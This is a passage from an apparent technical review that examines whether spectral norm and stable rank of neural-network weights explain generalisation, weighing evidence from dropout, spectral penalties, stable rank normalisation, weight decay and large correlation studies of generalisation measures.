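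None of these measurements covers convolutional filters, or the attention and feed-forward layers that contain most of a large transformer's weights. The best-known bounds multiply the spectral norms of all layers, so a lower norm in one layer is little evidence that the product is lower. Jin and colleagues measured a larger weight volume under dropout, but weight volume describes variation around the weights, not their singular values.

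### Activations

Several researchers have described dropout as producing low-rank networks, basing this on the networks' activations. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a deep linear network and a fully connected nonlinear network on synthetic data, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, dropping 60% of the units. In all three, the matrix of last-layer activations gradually approached low rank during training.

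Activations can be low-rank even when the weights are not, because activations also depend on the data and on all the earlier layers. If every input lies along one line, a layer with weights diag(1,1,1) produces activations of rank 1, although the weight matrix has stable rank 3. In Shehper and Vaswani's language models trained with Adam, the two ranks diverged, and the overfitting was visible only in the activations.

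The linear theory predicts low-rank activations more directly than low-rank weights. Dropout's nuclear-norm penalty applies to the map weighted by the input data. The singular values of this weighted map match those of the network's outputs on the data, up to a constant factor. The results of Balzano and colleagues fit this prediction, as do the output spectra that Pal and colleagues measured under DropBlock.

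The published curves are limited evidence that dropout caused the change in the spectrum, because they track a single dropout rate over time with no matching run without dropout. Balzano and colleagues also show that ordinary gradient descent changes only a few singular values of the weights, and they review theory in which weight decay produces low-rank activations. Some of the decline might therefore have occurred without any noise. Comparing several dropout rates, with everything else fixed, would separate the effect of dropout from these other effects.

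### When dropout still helps

In current language-model pretraining, noise often doesn't improve predictions, and when it doesn't, a favourable change in the spectrum has little practical use. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using each model's training text only once. They compared training without dropout to training with dropout rates of 10% for BERT and 30% for Pythia, and also tried dropout only during the first 35% of training.

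Models trained without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and BERT was better at answering questions after further training and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was worse than none. In a separate test of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds, a dropout rate of 15% did less harm than 30% but still slowed learning and made it less stable.

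This is probably because there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. When a model trains on each passage only once, the loss on each batch is measured on new data, so the generalisation gap is close to zero. Dropout then makes training noisier without the usual benefit. The added noise may have been especially harmful in the largest model, whose gradients were already noisy because each update used only four sequences.

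In Pythia 160M, Stolfo and colleagues found that dropout was associated with lower singular values. Liu and colleagues did not measure spectra, but they found that dropout was associated with worse predictions on new text in the same model. The two studies used separate training runs, so this is not a controlled result, but it is a reason not to treat smaller singular values as a benefit in themselves.

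Dropout helps more when a model trains on the same data many times. Wei and colleagues found a large gain on Penn Treebank, a text so small that training has to repeat it many times. Repetition also caused the overfitting in Shehper and Vaswani's 3-billion-parameter models, so it makes sense to use noise again when training large models on limited data. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT for two or three passes over much smaller data sets.

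## What happens to test error when the spectrum is changed directly

Dropout changes many things about a network at once, so the lower stable rank and the lower test error of the classifiers above may have separate causes. Changing the singular values directly is a better test of whether they affect test error, but an imperfect one, because a penalty on the spectrum can also change the margins, the fit to the training data and the effective learning rate.

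Batch normalisation after a layer can cancel the scale of the layer's weights. The loss then satisfies $L(cW) = L(W)$ for every $c > 0$, so $\nabla L(cW) = \nabla L(W)/c$. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, which makes each step four times as large relative to the weights. A penalty that only shrinks such a layer therefore doesn't restrict what it can compute, but it does raise the effective learning rate. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) cites several earlier analyses in which weight decay helps partly in this way.

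### Penalising the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add the following penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell \|W_\ell\|_2^2.$$

The gradient of the penalty $\tfrac12\|W\|_2^2$ is $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, where $v_1$ is the input direction that $W$ stretches most and $u_1$ is the matching output direction. A gradient step on this penalty therefore lowers the largest singular value and leaves the others unchanged. If $W$ starts as diag(3,1,1), repeated steps would shrink the 3 towards 1 and raise the stable rank from 1.22 towards 3. Weight decay would shrink all three values by the same factor.

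A full singular value decomposition at every training step would be slow, so Yoshida and Miyato use *power iteration*. Starting from a random vector $v$, the method computes $u = Wv$, replaces $v$ with $W^\top u$, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along the $i$-th singular direction by $\sigma_i^2$, so the leading direction soon dominates. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(3,1,1)$, one round multiplies the first component by 9 and leaves the others unchanged. The weights change little between training steps, so the method keeps $v$ from one step to the next, and one round per step was enough.

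For a convolutional layer, the method arranges the kernel as a matrix with one row per output channel. The norm of this matrix only approximates how much the layer can stretch an image, because the kernel acts on overlapping patches. For instance, the kernel (1,1) has norm √2 as a one-row matrix, but convolving with it doubles a long constant signal.

The table gives test accuracies in percent. Adversarial training here means that half of the loss comes from inputs shifted in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

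| Network and data | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Adversarial | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 69.7 |
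| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 69.7 |

The spectral norm penalty gave lower test error than adversarial training and no penalty in all eight settings, and lower than weight decay in six. With batches of 64, its average advantage over weight decay was about 0.2 points, and weight decay did better in both comparisons on CIFAR-100. With batches of 4,096, the average advantage was about 2 points. There are no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

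Yoshida and Miyato also claim that their method had the smallest generalisation gap everywhere except on STL-10. But in their figures, weight decay had a smaller gap for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small batches (8.0 points compared with 9.5).

In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the singular values were highly skewed without a penalty. Weight decay and adversarial training made them smaller but left them skewed, while the spectral norm penalty made them nearly equal. The better test accuracy therefore came with a lower spectral norm and, judging by the shape of the spectrum, a higher stable rank.

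Training fit probably does not explain the gains, because every network exceeded 95% training accuracy. Yoshida and Miyato do not report margins, but they do report that the DenseNet with the spectral norm penalty had the sharpest minimum of the four, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. DenseNet normally uses batch normalisation, and shrinking the weights of a layer before batch normalisation increases this sharpness, because halving the weights quadruples the curvature. A change in the effective learning rate is therefore a serious competing explanation for the gains, especially with large batches, where the original learning rate may well have been poorly chosen.

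Their explanation is that the penalty makes the network less sensitive to changes in test inputs. As evidence, they show that the gradient of the loss with respect to test inputs grew along with the generalisation gap. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss grows when the network makes more confident mistakes, even if the Jacobian $J$ stays the same. This gradient is $J^\top(\pi - y)$, where $\pi$ contains the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

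### Normalising the stable rank

Spectral normalisation estimates each weight matrix's largest singular value by power iteration and divides the matrix by it. Sanyal and colleagues point out that the smallest change that brings the spectral norm down to 1 is instead to clip the singular values, replacing any above 1 with 1. Clipping can raise the stable rank, which division leaves unchanged. For example, dividing diag(3,1,1) by 3 leaves its stable rank at 1.22, while clipping gives diag(1,1,1), which has a stable rank of 3.

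Their own method, stable rank normalisation, starts with spectral normalisation and then enforces an upper limit $r$ on the stable rank:

1. Divide $W$ by its spectral norm, so that the largest singular value is 1.
2. Subtract the leading part $u_1v_1^\top$, which leaves a remainder $R$.
3. If $\|R\|_F \le \sqrt{r-1}$, the stable rank is already at most $r$, so change nothing more.
4. Otherwise, multiply $R$ by $\sqrt{r-1}/\|R\|_F$ and add the leading part back.

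After the last step, the leading part contributes 1 to the squared Frobenius norm and the remainder contributes $r-1$. Since the spectral norm is still 1, the stable rank is exactly $r$.

Sanyal and colleagues prove that this is the closest matrix to the original, in Frobenius norm, that has the required stable rank and the same leading singular value. In their example, they reduce the stable rank of the 3 × 3 identity matrix from 3 to 2.

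| Method | Result | Spectral norm | Distance from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one singular value | diag(1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the leading value, shrink the rest | diag(1, 0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.41 |
| Let the leading value grow as well | diag(1.21, 0.85, 0.85) | 1.21 | 0.29 |

The last solution is closest but raises the spectral norm, so the experiments use the second.

They set $r$ to 30% or 50% of the matrix's smaller dimension. These limits are fairly loose. A large square random Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about 25% of its width, so neither limit would affect it. A random 3 × 3 convolution kernel with equally many input and output channels starts with a stable rank of about 56% of its smaller dimension, so both limits would reduce it.

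On CIFAR-100, stable rank normalisation gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training and spectral normalisation for five architectures, except that AlexNet with the 50% limit only matched spectral normalisation. ResNet110 reached 73.1% with stable rank normalisation, 71.5% with spectral normalisation and 72.4% with ordinary training. The 1.6-point gain over spectral normalisation is better evidence about the effect of stable rank than the 0.7-point gain over ordinary training, because both normalised networks have a spectral norm of about 1 in every layer.

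The gain also depended on the learning rate. With ResNet110 and an initial rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, all the methods scored between 69.0% and 69.3% without weight decay. With weight decay, spectral normalisation alone was best at 71.35%, ahead of stable rank normalisation at 70.6% and ordinary training at 70.4%. Because the benefit of stable rank normalisation disappeared at the lower learning rate, it is weak evidence that a lower stable rank helps in itself.

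Batch normalisation, which all these architectures except AlexNet use, complicates the result further. It cancels the scale of each output channel separately, so the weight matrices diag(1,1,1) and diag(3,1,1) compute the same function when followed by batch normalisation, even though their stable ranks are 3 and 1.22. A network can therefore meet a limit on stable rank partly by enlarging the weights of a few channels, without becoming any simpler.

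Sanyal and colleagues also trained networks on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. After 50 epochs, a WideResNet had a training error of 1.22% with ordinary training, 17.24% with spectral normalisation and 29.04% with the 30% limit on stable rank. Spectral normalisation accounted for more than half of the total increase in error, yet it slightly lowered this architecture's test accuracy on the true labels, so resistance to memorising random labels does not guarantee better predictions. Training also stopped after a fixed number of epochs, so the test may measure how fast a network memorises rather than how much it can memorise.

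When Sanyal and colleagues stopped every run at 99% training accuracy, stable rank normalisation still gave the best test accuracy for four of the architectures, so its advantage there did not come simply from fitting the true labels less closely. AlexNet, however, never exceeded 55% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the 30% limit. At a higher learning rate, its generalisation gap kept shrinking as the limit was lowered, but its test error was lowest at the 50% limit.

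The effect on margins is harder to judge. For individual images, Sanyal and colleagues divided the main term of the PAC-Bayes bound by the squared margin and took the logarithm. At the 90th percentile, spectral normalisation cut this value from 11.18 to 4.5 for the WideResNet, again with no gain in test accuracy. For ResNet110, adding the limit on stable rank lowered it only from 7.4 to 7.2. Sanyal and colleagues state that the limit reduced this network's stable rank to 30% of its original value. If the margins had not changed, that reduction would have lowered the natural logarithm by 1.2, or the base-10 logarithm by 0.5. Either the stable ranks fell by less than stated or the margins shrank too.

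### Opposite changes with similar gains

Yoshida and Miyato flattened the spectrum and Sanyal and colleagues concentrated it, but both report better test accuracy. So a high stable rank can't be good or bad in itself, at least for image classifiers like these.

The PAC-Bayes bound is compatible with both results. Shrinking a layer's largest singular value lowers its spectral norm and its Frobenius norm, while shrinking the others lowers only the Frobenius norm. Either change tightens the bound if the margins and the other layers stay the same. For example, changing diag(3,1,1) to either diag(2,1,1) or diag(3,½,½) tightens the bound, although the first change raises the stable rank and the second lowers it.

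Spectral normalisation does not fit this account so well, because it greatly tightened the bound for two architectures whose test accuracy fell slightly. One possible reason is that batch normalisation already undoes the effect of dividing a layer by a constant. Another is that the gains come from something the two successful methods share, such as a moderate restraint on the weights or a better effective learning rate. The studies cannot settle this because they use different baselines (only Sanyal and colleagues include weight decay in ordinary training) and neither applies both methods to the same network. A comparison at equal margins would be more informative.

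### A penalty that adapts to the weights

Zhao, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Networks with Adaptive Regularization*, let the network learn which directions to penalise. For a $p \times d$ weight matrix $W$, they add

$$\lambda\,\|\Omega_r^{1/2}W\Omega_c^{1/2}\|_F^2 - \lambda\,\big(d\ln\det\Omega_r + p\ln\det\Omega_c\big)$$

to the loss. The matrices $\Omega_r$ and $\Omega_c$ set the strength of the penalty along each output and input direction. If both are the identity, this is weight decay. The logarithms stop training from escaping the penalty by shrinking $\Omega_r$ and $\Omega_c$ to zero.

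Training alternates between updating the weights and updating these two matrices. To update $\Omega_r$, the method finds the eigenvalues of $W\Omega_cW^\top$, divides $d$ by each, and clips the results to a fixed range. If $W$ is diag(3,1,1) and $\Omega_c$ is the identity, the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 1, so $\Omega_r$ is diag(⅓,3,3) before clipping. The penalty on each weak direction is then nine times that on the strong one at the same size, which should concentrate the spectrum.

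Zhao and colleagues tested the method on SARCOS, where a network predicts the torques at seven joints of a robot arm from their positions, velocities and accelerations. They penalised only the last layer, a 100 × 7 matrix. The Frobenius norms and seven-torque averages below are calculated from their published figures.

| Training | Spectral norm | Stable rank | Frobenius norm | Mean explained variance, test data |
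|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.96 | 4.48 | 2.03 | 0.489 |
| Weight decay | 0.92 | 4.83 | 2.02 | not reported |
| Adaptive penalty | 0.70 | 2.88 | 1.19 | 0.520 |

The adaptive penalty lowered both the spectral norm and the stable rank, and improved the predictions for all seven torques. Weight decay slightly raised the stable rank, whereas it lowered it in Martin and Mahoney's MiniAlexNet. Zhao and colleagues argue that the penalty's reductions in norm and stable rank help to explain its better predictions, including an advantage over weight decay, but they don't include weight decay in their table of prediction scores. Batch normalisation reached 0.510, achieving most of the improvement without the adaptive penalty.

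This is a regression problem, so there are no margins to check. The earlier layers could also have compensated for the smaller last layer by producing larger activations. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues say the method reaches better minima of the loss, which suggests that it changed the optimisation as well as the spectrum.

The stable rank itself can also serve as the penalty. In *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a version that switches off once the summed stable ranks fall below a threshold. Of the penalties they compared, it gave a small fully connected network the best accuracy on CIFAR-10.

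Xiao and colleagues justify the penalty with the bound that contains the sum of stable ranks, but following the penalty's gradient does not straightforwardly improve that bound. Rescaling a matrix leaves its stable rank unchanged, so a small gradient step on the penalty hardly changes the Frobenius norm. The step shrinks the lower singular values and raises the largest. Raising the largest loosens the bound, so the bound does not explain any benefit the penalty may have.

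### Weight decay and small batches

Ordinary training settings can also lower the rank. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022), the explanation is that weight decay makes a network forget its older updates. With learning rate $\mu$ and weight decay $\lambda$, unrolling the last $n$ steps of training gives

$$W_T = (1-2\mu\lambda)^n\,W_{T-n} + (\text{contributions of the last } n \text{ gradients}).$$

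In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank one. A batch of $B$ examples gives a gradient of rank at most $B$, so the last $n$ gradients together have rank at most $nB$. Everything older fades exponentially. If the norm of the weights settles down, the normalised matrix ends up within $\epsilon$ of one whose rank is at most about

$$\frac{B\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

The formula suggests that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lower the rank, but the limit it gives is very loose. In a network 10,000 units wide with batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.008, the limit is about 7,100 even for $\epsilon = 0.3$.

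Experiments with ResNet-18 and other networks confirmed all three trends. Here the rank is the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest, usually a thousandth, so it counts weak directions that barely affect the stable rank. Without weight decay, the batch size made little difference.

Galanti and colleagues tested generalisation by comparing ResNet-18 models that all fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly. Smaller batches gave lower rank and higher test accuracy. This rules out training accuracy as the explanation, which Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment could not do. But smaller batches also mean noisier gradients and more steps, and either could raise test accuracy independently of rank. Galanti and colleagues conclude that the low-rank bias has only a "marginal effect on generalization".

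Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove a stronger result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared error. If the gradient, including weight decay with a constant coefficient, is zero for every possible batch, the first weight matrix has rank at most one. Swapping one example in a batch for another leaves the gradient at zero, so every example must contribute the same matrix to it.

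That condition is too strong to be useful. Each example's contribution is a column vector times the transposed input, so two inputs that point in different directions can contribute the same matrix only if that matrix is zero. On ordinary data, the weight matrix is then also zero, and the network's output does not depend on its input. A second theorem allows small gradients of size $\varepsilon$ and places the weights within $2B\varepsilon/\mu_V$ of a rank-one matrix, where $\mu_V$ is the strength of the weight decay. On MNIST, with $B = 64$, $\mu_V = 1$ and gradients as large as 92, this bound is almost 12,000.

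On MNIST, raising the weight decay from 0.00001 to 1 lowered the first layer's stable rank from 600 to about 1. On California housing prices, the stable rank was close to 1 only with strong weight decay, and Chen and colleagues found that neither it nor the generalisation gap depended much on batch size. Their results show that strong weight decay can nearly eliminate all but one direction in a layer's weights. They are poor evidence that doing so improves predictions, because the smaller generalisation gap in the housing experiment came with a higher training error.

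### Subtracting from every singular value

Dropout in a linear network subtracts the same amount from every singular value of the whole map. Andriianov and colleagues apply this kind of shrinkage to each weight matrix. The optimiser first takes its usual step, which gives a matrix $Z = U\Sigma V^\top$. Spectral weight decay then sets

$$W = Z - \eta\lambda\,UV^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. This approximates a step on the nuclear norm. Each singular value falls by $\eta\lambda$ instead of shrinking in proportion to its size. A short series of matrix multiplications approximates $UV^\top$ without a full decomposition.

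The study tracks effective rank because one large singular value can bring stable rank close to 1 even when many directions are active. In a language model with 257 million parameters, the method reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 but raised the validation loss by 1.1% compared with no decay. Stronger decay lowered the rank further and raised the loss more. The method was meant to make the model easier to compress, and the lower rank did not improve its predictions.

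Label noise gave a different result. Andriianov and colleagues replaced up to 60% of the training labels at random, trained for a fixed number of epochs and tested on correct labels. They used a fully connected network and a recurrent one (a GRU) on 3,000 MNIST images, and fine-tuned BERT on four text data sets. For BERT, both kinds of decay pulled the weights towards their pretrained values instead of zero. The table gives percentage test accuracy at 60% noise, averaged over five random choices of wrong labels.

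| Network and data | No decay | Ordinary decay | Spectral decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 45.7 | 45.8 | 63.6 |
| GRU, MNIST | 51.7 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| BERT, AG News | 44.1 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| BERT, DBpedia | 73.7 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 41.0 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 29.8 | 38.6 | 42.8 |

The MNIST results are the strongest evidence in this section that the distribution of the singular values matters. Both kinds of decay acted on the same matrices, and Andriianov and colleagues tuned the strength of each. Ordinary decay brought almost no improvement, so making the weights smaller was not enough. For BERT, ordinary decay brought most of the improvement, and spectral decay added 1 to 5 points.

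The advantage of spectral decay depended on the label noise, much as the best dropout rate does in Mori and Mignacco's model. With 10% wrong labels, the fully connected network had exactly the same average accuracy and spread with spectral decay as with no decay, presumably because the tuned strength was zero. The GRU still gained about three points of accuracy.

The better networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels, so training fit certainly changed. This is how the method should work, but slower learning would have the same effect if training stops after a fixed number of epochs. Stopping ordinary training earlier might therefore bring some of the same benefit. Andriianov and colleagues left out that comparison because it requires correctly labelled validation data, although they used such data to tune both kinds of decay. They do not report margins or singular values for the networks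 trained on noisy labels, so the link from lower effective rank to less memorising is inferred from the form of the penalty.

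## Whether the two measures predict generalisation across networks

A useful proxy should rank networks by how well they generalise when they differ in depth, optimiser or dropout rate, even if nobody has changed their singular values directly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), training more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and calculating about 40 measures for each. Neyshabur had also helped prove the PAC-Bayes bound that contains both the spectral norm and the stable rank.

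The main analysis covers 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) with three options each: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, width and depth. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. Almost all the networks got over 99% of their training images right, so the gap was nearly the same as the test error. Before measuring the norms, Jiang and colleagues merged each batch normalisation step into the weights of the layer before it. The norms therefore describe what a layer does to its input, rather than an arbitrary scale that the normalisation would cancel.

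### Rank correlations for the two measures

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$, which is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. A $\tau$ of 0.5 means that the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly, and 0 is no better than guessing. Generalisation bounds give reason to expect positive values.

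Pooling all the pairs can be misleading, because a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, and averaged $\tau$ over all settings of the other six. On this controlled test, the depth-only measure averages only 0.11 across the seven hyperparameters.

The last column of the table gives the main term of the PAC-Bayes bound, divided by the squared margin.

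| Hyperparameter varied | Product of spectral norms | Sum of stable ranks | PAC-Bayes main term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | −0.72 | 0.35 | −0.76 |
| Batch size | −0.46 | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Learning rate | −0.72 | 0.74 | −0.67 |
| Weight decay | −0.14 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Optimiser | −0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Width | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Depth | −0.91 | −0.90 | −0.91 |
| Average of the seven | −0.48 | 0.24 | −0.43 |
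| All pairs pooled | −0.56 | −0.01 | −0.54 |

The correlation between the product of spectral norms and the generalisation gap has the wrong sign in every row. Networks with larger spectral norms tended to generalise better, and dividing by the margin did not change this. The sum of stable ranks was a better predictor. When the dropout rate, batch size, learning rate, weight decay or optimiser varied, a lower sum usually went with a smaller generalisation gap, as the bound suggests for a fixed spectral norm. Varying the width made almost no difference to this result, and varying the depth reversed it.

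The reversal with depth probably says more about adding up layers than about stable rank. The networks had 7, 13 or 25 convolutional layers, and the deeper ones generalised better. A sum over 25 layers exceeds a sum over 7 unless the average stable rank falls by more than 72%. The product of spectral norms is just as sensitive to how one combines the layers. Jiang and colleagues also tried

$$d\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|_2^2\Big)^{1/d},$$

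the sum of squared spectral norms after rescaling all $d$ layers to have the same norm. Its correlation with the gap when depth varied was +0.91 instead of −0.91. At a fixed depth this formula orders networks exactly as the plain product does, so the other six correlations stayed the same. A defender of stable rank can therefore reasonably set the depth result aside, but the spectral norm's negative correlations at fixed depth remain.

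A measure that consistently has the wrong sign is still informative. Jiang and colleagues calculated how informative each measure is about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, whether the correlation is positive or negative, on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of spectral norms scored 0.24 and the sum of stable ranks 0.00. When depth was already known, the scores were 0.10 and 0.08. Most of the spectral norm's apparent advantage therefore came from its correlation with depth.

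Jiang and colleagues computed stable rank in a slightly non-standard way in this study. For each convolutional layer, they used the Frobenius norm of the kernel but the spectral norm of the full operation on an image. The resulting ratio is roughly the layer's stable rank divided by the number of image positions. The sum therefore weights layers unequally, but in the same way for all networks of the same depth.

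### Networks that differ only in dropout rate

The first row of the table is the most direct test of the claims about noise. It compares networks trained with dropout rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and otherwise identical settings, in up to 729 groups of three. Raising the dropout rate nearly always narrowed the generalisation gap, and the rate alone orders the networks with a $\tau$ of 0.97. The correlations therefore imply that raising the rate also raised the product of spectral norms in about 85% of comparisons and lowered the sum of stable ranks in about two thirds.

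These results are unlikely to be due to chance. Across five repetitions of the experiment, the average correlations were −0.72 for the spectral norms and 0.37 for the stable ranks, with standard deviations of about 0.01. On SVHN, the correlation for the product of spectral norms was −0.58.

Nguyen and colleagues expected noise to shrink both the spectral norm and the stable rank, but they measured only last layers. In the networks of Jiang and colleagues, measurements that include every layer show a lower stable rank with noise, as predicted, but a larger spectral norm. Martin and Mahoney saw the same combination in two hidden layers of MiniAlexNet. The larger spectral norms also outweigh the lower stable ranks in the PAC-Bayes bound. The bound's main term usually rose with the dropout rate while the generalisation gap fell, so dropout did not help these networks by tightening the bound.

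Longer training may explain part of the rise in the spectral norms. When the dropout rate varied, networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 had smaller generalisation gaps, with a $\tau$ of −0.86, so dropout must have slowed the fit. The weights also ended up further from their starting values. Because training stopped at a fixed loss, networks with more dropout went through more updates, which gave their weights more time to grow. The effect on the norms might be smaller if every network trained for the same number of steps.

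Stable rank's correlation of 0.35 is modest, but few other measures did as well when dropout varied. The best measure overall was a form of sharpness, the sensitivity of the training loss to changes in the weights. It averaged 0.52 across the seven hyperparameters, but only 0.15 for dropout. For comparison, the true generalisation gap, with random errors of about two percentage points added, would score 0.66. Stable rank's correlation does not show that it affects generalisation.

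### Worst-case failures

Averages can hide settings in which a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a satisfactory theory must work under all the conditions it claims to cover, so they judged each measure by its worst result. They took pairs of settings that differ in one respect, trained ten networks with each setting, and made all 100 comparisons between the two groups. The *sign-error* is the share of these comparisons in which a measure wrongly predicts which network generalises better, with more weight on comparisons where the generalisation gaps differ clearly. Random guessing would give a sign-error of 0.5.

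The study made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures, including the product of spectral norms and the sum of stable ranks. The networks varied in learning rate, depth, width, training set and training set size. Each measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings.

That criterion is very strict, because a measure that is right almost everywhere could still fail it. The results for single hyperparameters are more useful. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but nearly all predicted the effect of depth poorly. Changing the width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings were clear enough to use. Measures based on spectral norms also did poorly on average, as Jiang and colleagues had found. However, norm-based measures as a group did better than others when the learning rate changed. None of these networks used dropout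 or weight decay, so the study does not test how either proxy responds to noise.

Dziugaite and colleagues also compared the exact spectral norm of each convolution with the approximation that Yoshida and Miyato used, which takes less compute, and their findings were not noticeably different. Errors in that approximation are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results of spectral norms.

Some of the evidence supports these measures. A separate test used each measure to predict the size of the generalisation gap itself, with one scaling factor and one constant for all the networks. Many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a prediction that ignored the network, so they evidently contain some information about generalisation that carries over between settings.

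A linear classifier shows how a norm can predict the gap without affecting it. A support vector machine uses the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If the classes are far apart, small weights are enough and the classifier is likely to do well on new data, so the norm is a good proxy. But doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any predictions, so the relation holds only among classifiers trained in the usual way. Dziugaite and colleagues use this example to argue that one can't expect a theory to hold under every intervention. The same argument could reconcile the negative correlations for spectral norms with the benefits Yoshida and Miyato saw from penalising them, since different training settings and a direct penalty change the norm for different reasons.

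Small changes in training can also make a measure unreliable, and *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile in this way. On its fragility scale, parameter count scores 0, the sum of stable ranks about 0.2 and a PAC-Bayes measure of flatness about 0.5, which suggests that stable rank is one of the steadier measures. But a steady measure can still predict poorly. Parameter count had an average correlation of −0.15 with the generalisation gap in the networks of Jiang and colleagues.

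### What weights and training data cannot reveal

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, without further assumptions, no measure can accurately estimate the generalisation gap for every network. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. No bound that depends only on the weights and the training data can be uniformly tight when the network is large enough to fit the training set in many ways.

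Suppose a network can fit any assignment of two labels to 1,000 images. It is trained on 500 of them and tested on images drawn at random from all 1,000. If it labels the other 500 correctly, its error is zero. If the correct labels for those 500 are coin flips, it gets about 250 of the 1,000 images wrong, an error of about 25%. The weights and training data are the same in both cases, so the spectral norm, the stable rank and any other quantity calculated from them are also the same. The best compromise when estimating the error from these quantities is 12.5%, which is wrong by about 12.5 percentage points in either case.

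The general theorem gives the same figure of about 1/8. If the training set is no larger than half the network's VC dimension, every estimate is wrong by at least that much for a large share of possible combinations of training algorithm and labelling. Gastpar and colleagues stress that these are not just a few strange cases, because the argument works for ordinary images if one assumes nothing about how they relate to their labels.

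Knowing the training algorithm is not always enough to estimate its error. A parity function computes whether a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so an algorithm that learns a parity function is either always right or right half the time. If there are fewer examples than input bits, several parity functions fit the data, and no calculation can reliably determine whether the algorithm has picked the correct one. Gastpar and colleagues prove a general trade-off between learning and estimation, showing that an algorithm that learns certain problems well must have an error that is hard to estimate on some others.

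The theorem is a more serious problem for guarantees than for proxies. It concerns the size of the error across all possible labellings, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same photographs with real labels. A measure could rank those networks well without contradicting the theorem. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may not consider uniform tightness an important goal, and that researchers can often check empirically whether a bound is tight for a particular network. They recommend that anyone proposing a new bound specify the data or algorithms for which they expect it to be tight. For spectral norm and stable rank, this would mean claiming predictive power only for particular architectures and kinds of data.

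### Uniform convergence and training set size

Both of the best-known spectral bounds hold for every set of weights at once. Such results rely on *uniform convergence*, which limits the largest difference between training and test error over a whole set of networks. These bounds can be too loose to be useful even when the set includes only the networks that gradient descent finds. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of linear classifiers and neural networks where every classifier that training produces has a test error below some small $\epsilon$, but uniform convergence over exactly those classifiers gives a bound larger than $1-\epsilon$.

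A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let each input have one signal coordinate, equal to its label of +1 or −1, and a million coordinates of Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 200. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on 100 examples gives weights proportional to

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{100} y_i x_i.$$

The classifier is almost never wrong on a new input, because the signal adds 100 to the score of the correct class, while the noise typically changes it by only about 2. The noise has so little effect because random vectors in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular.

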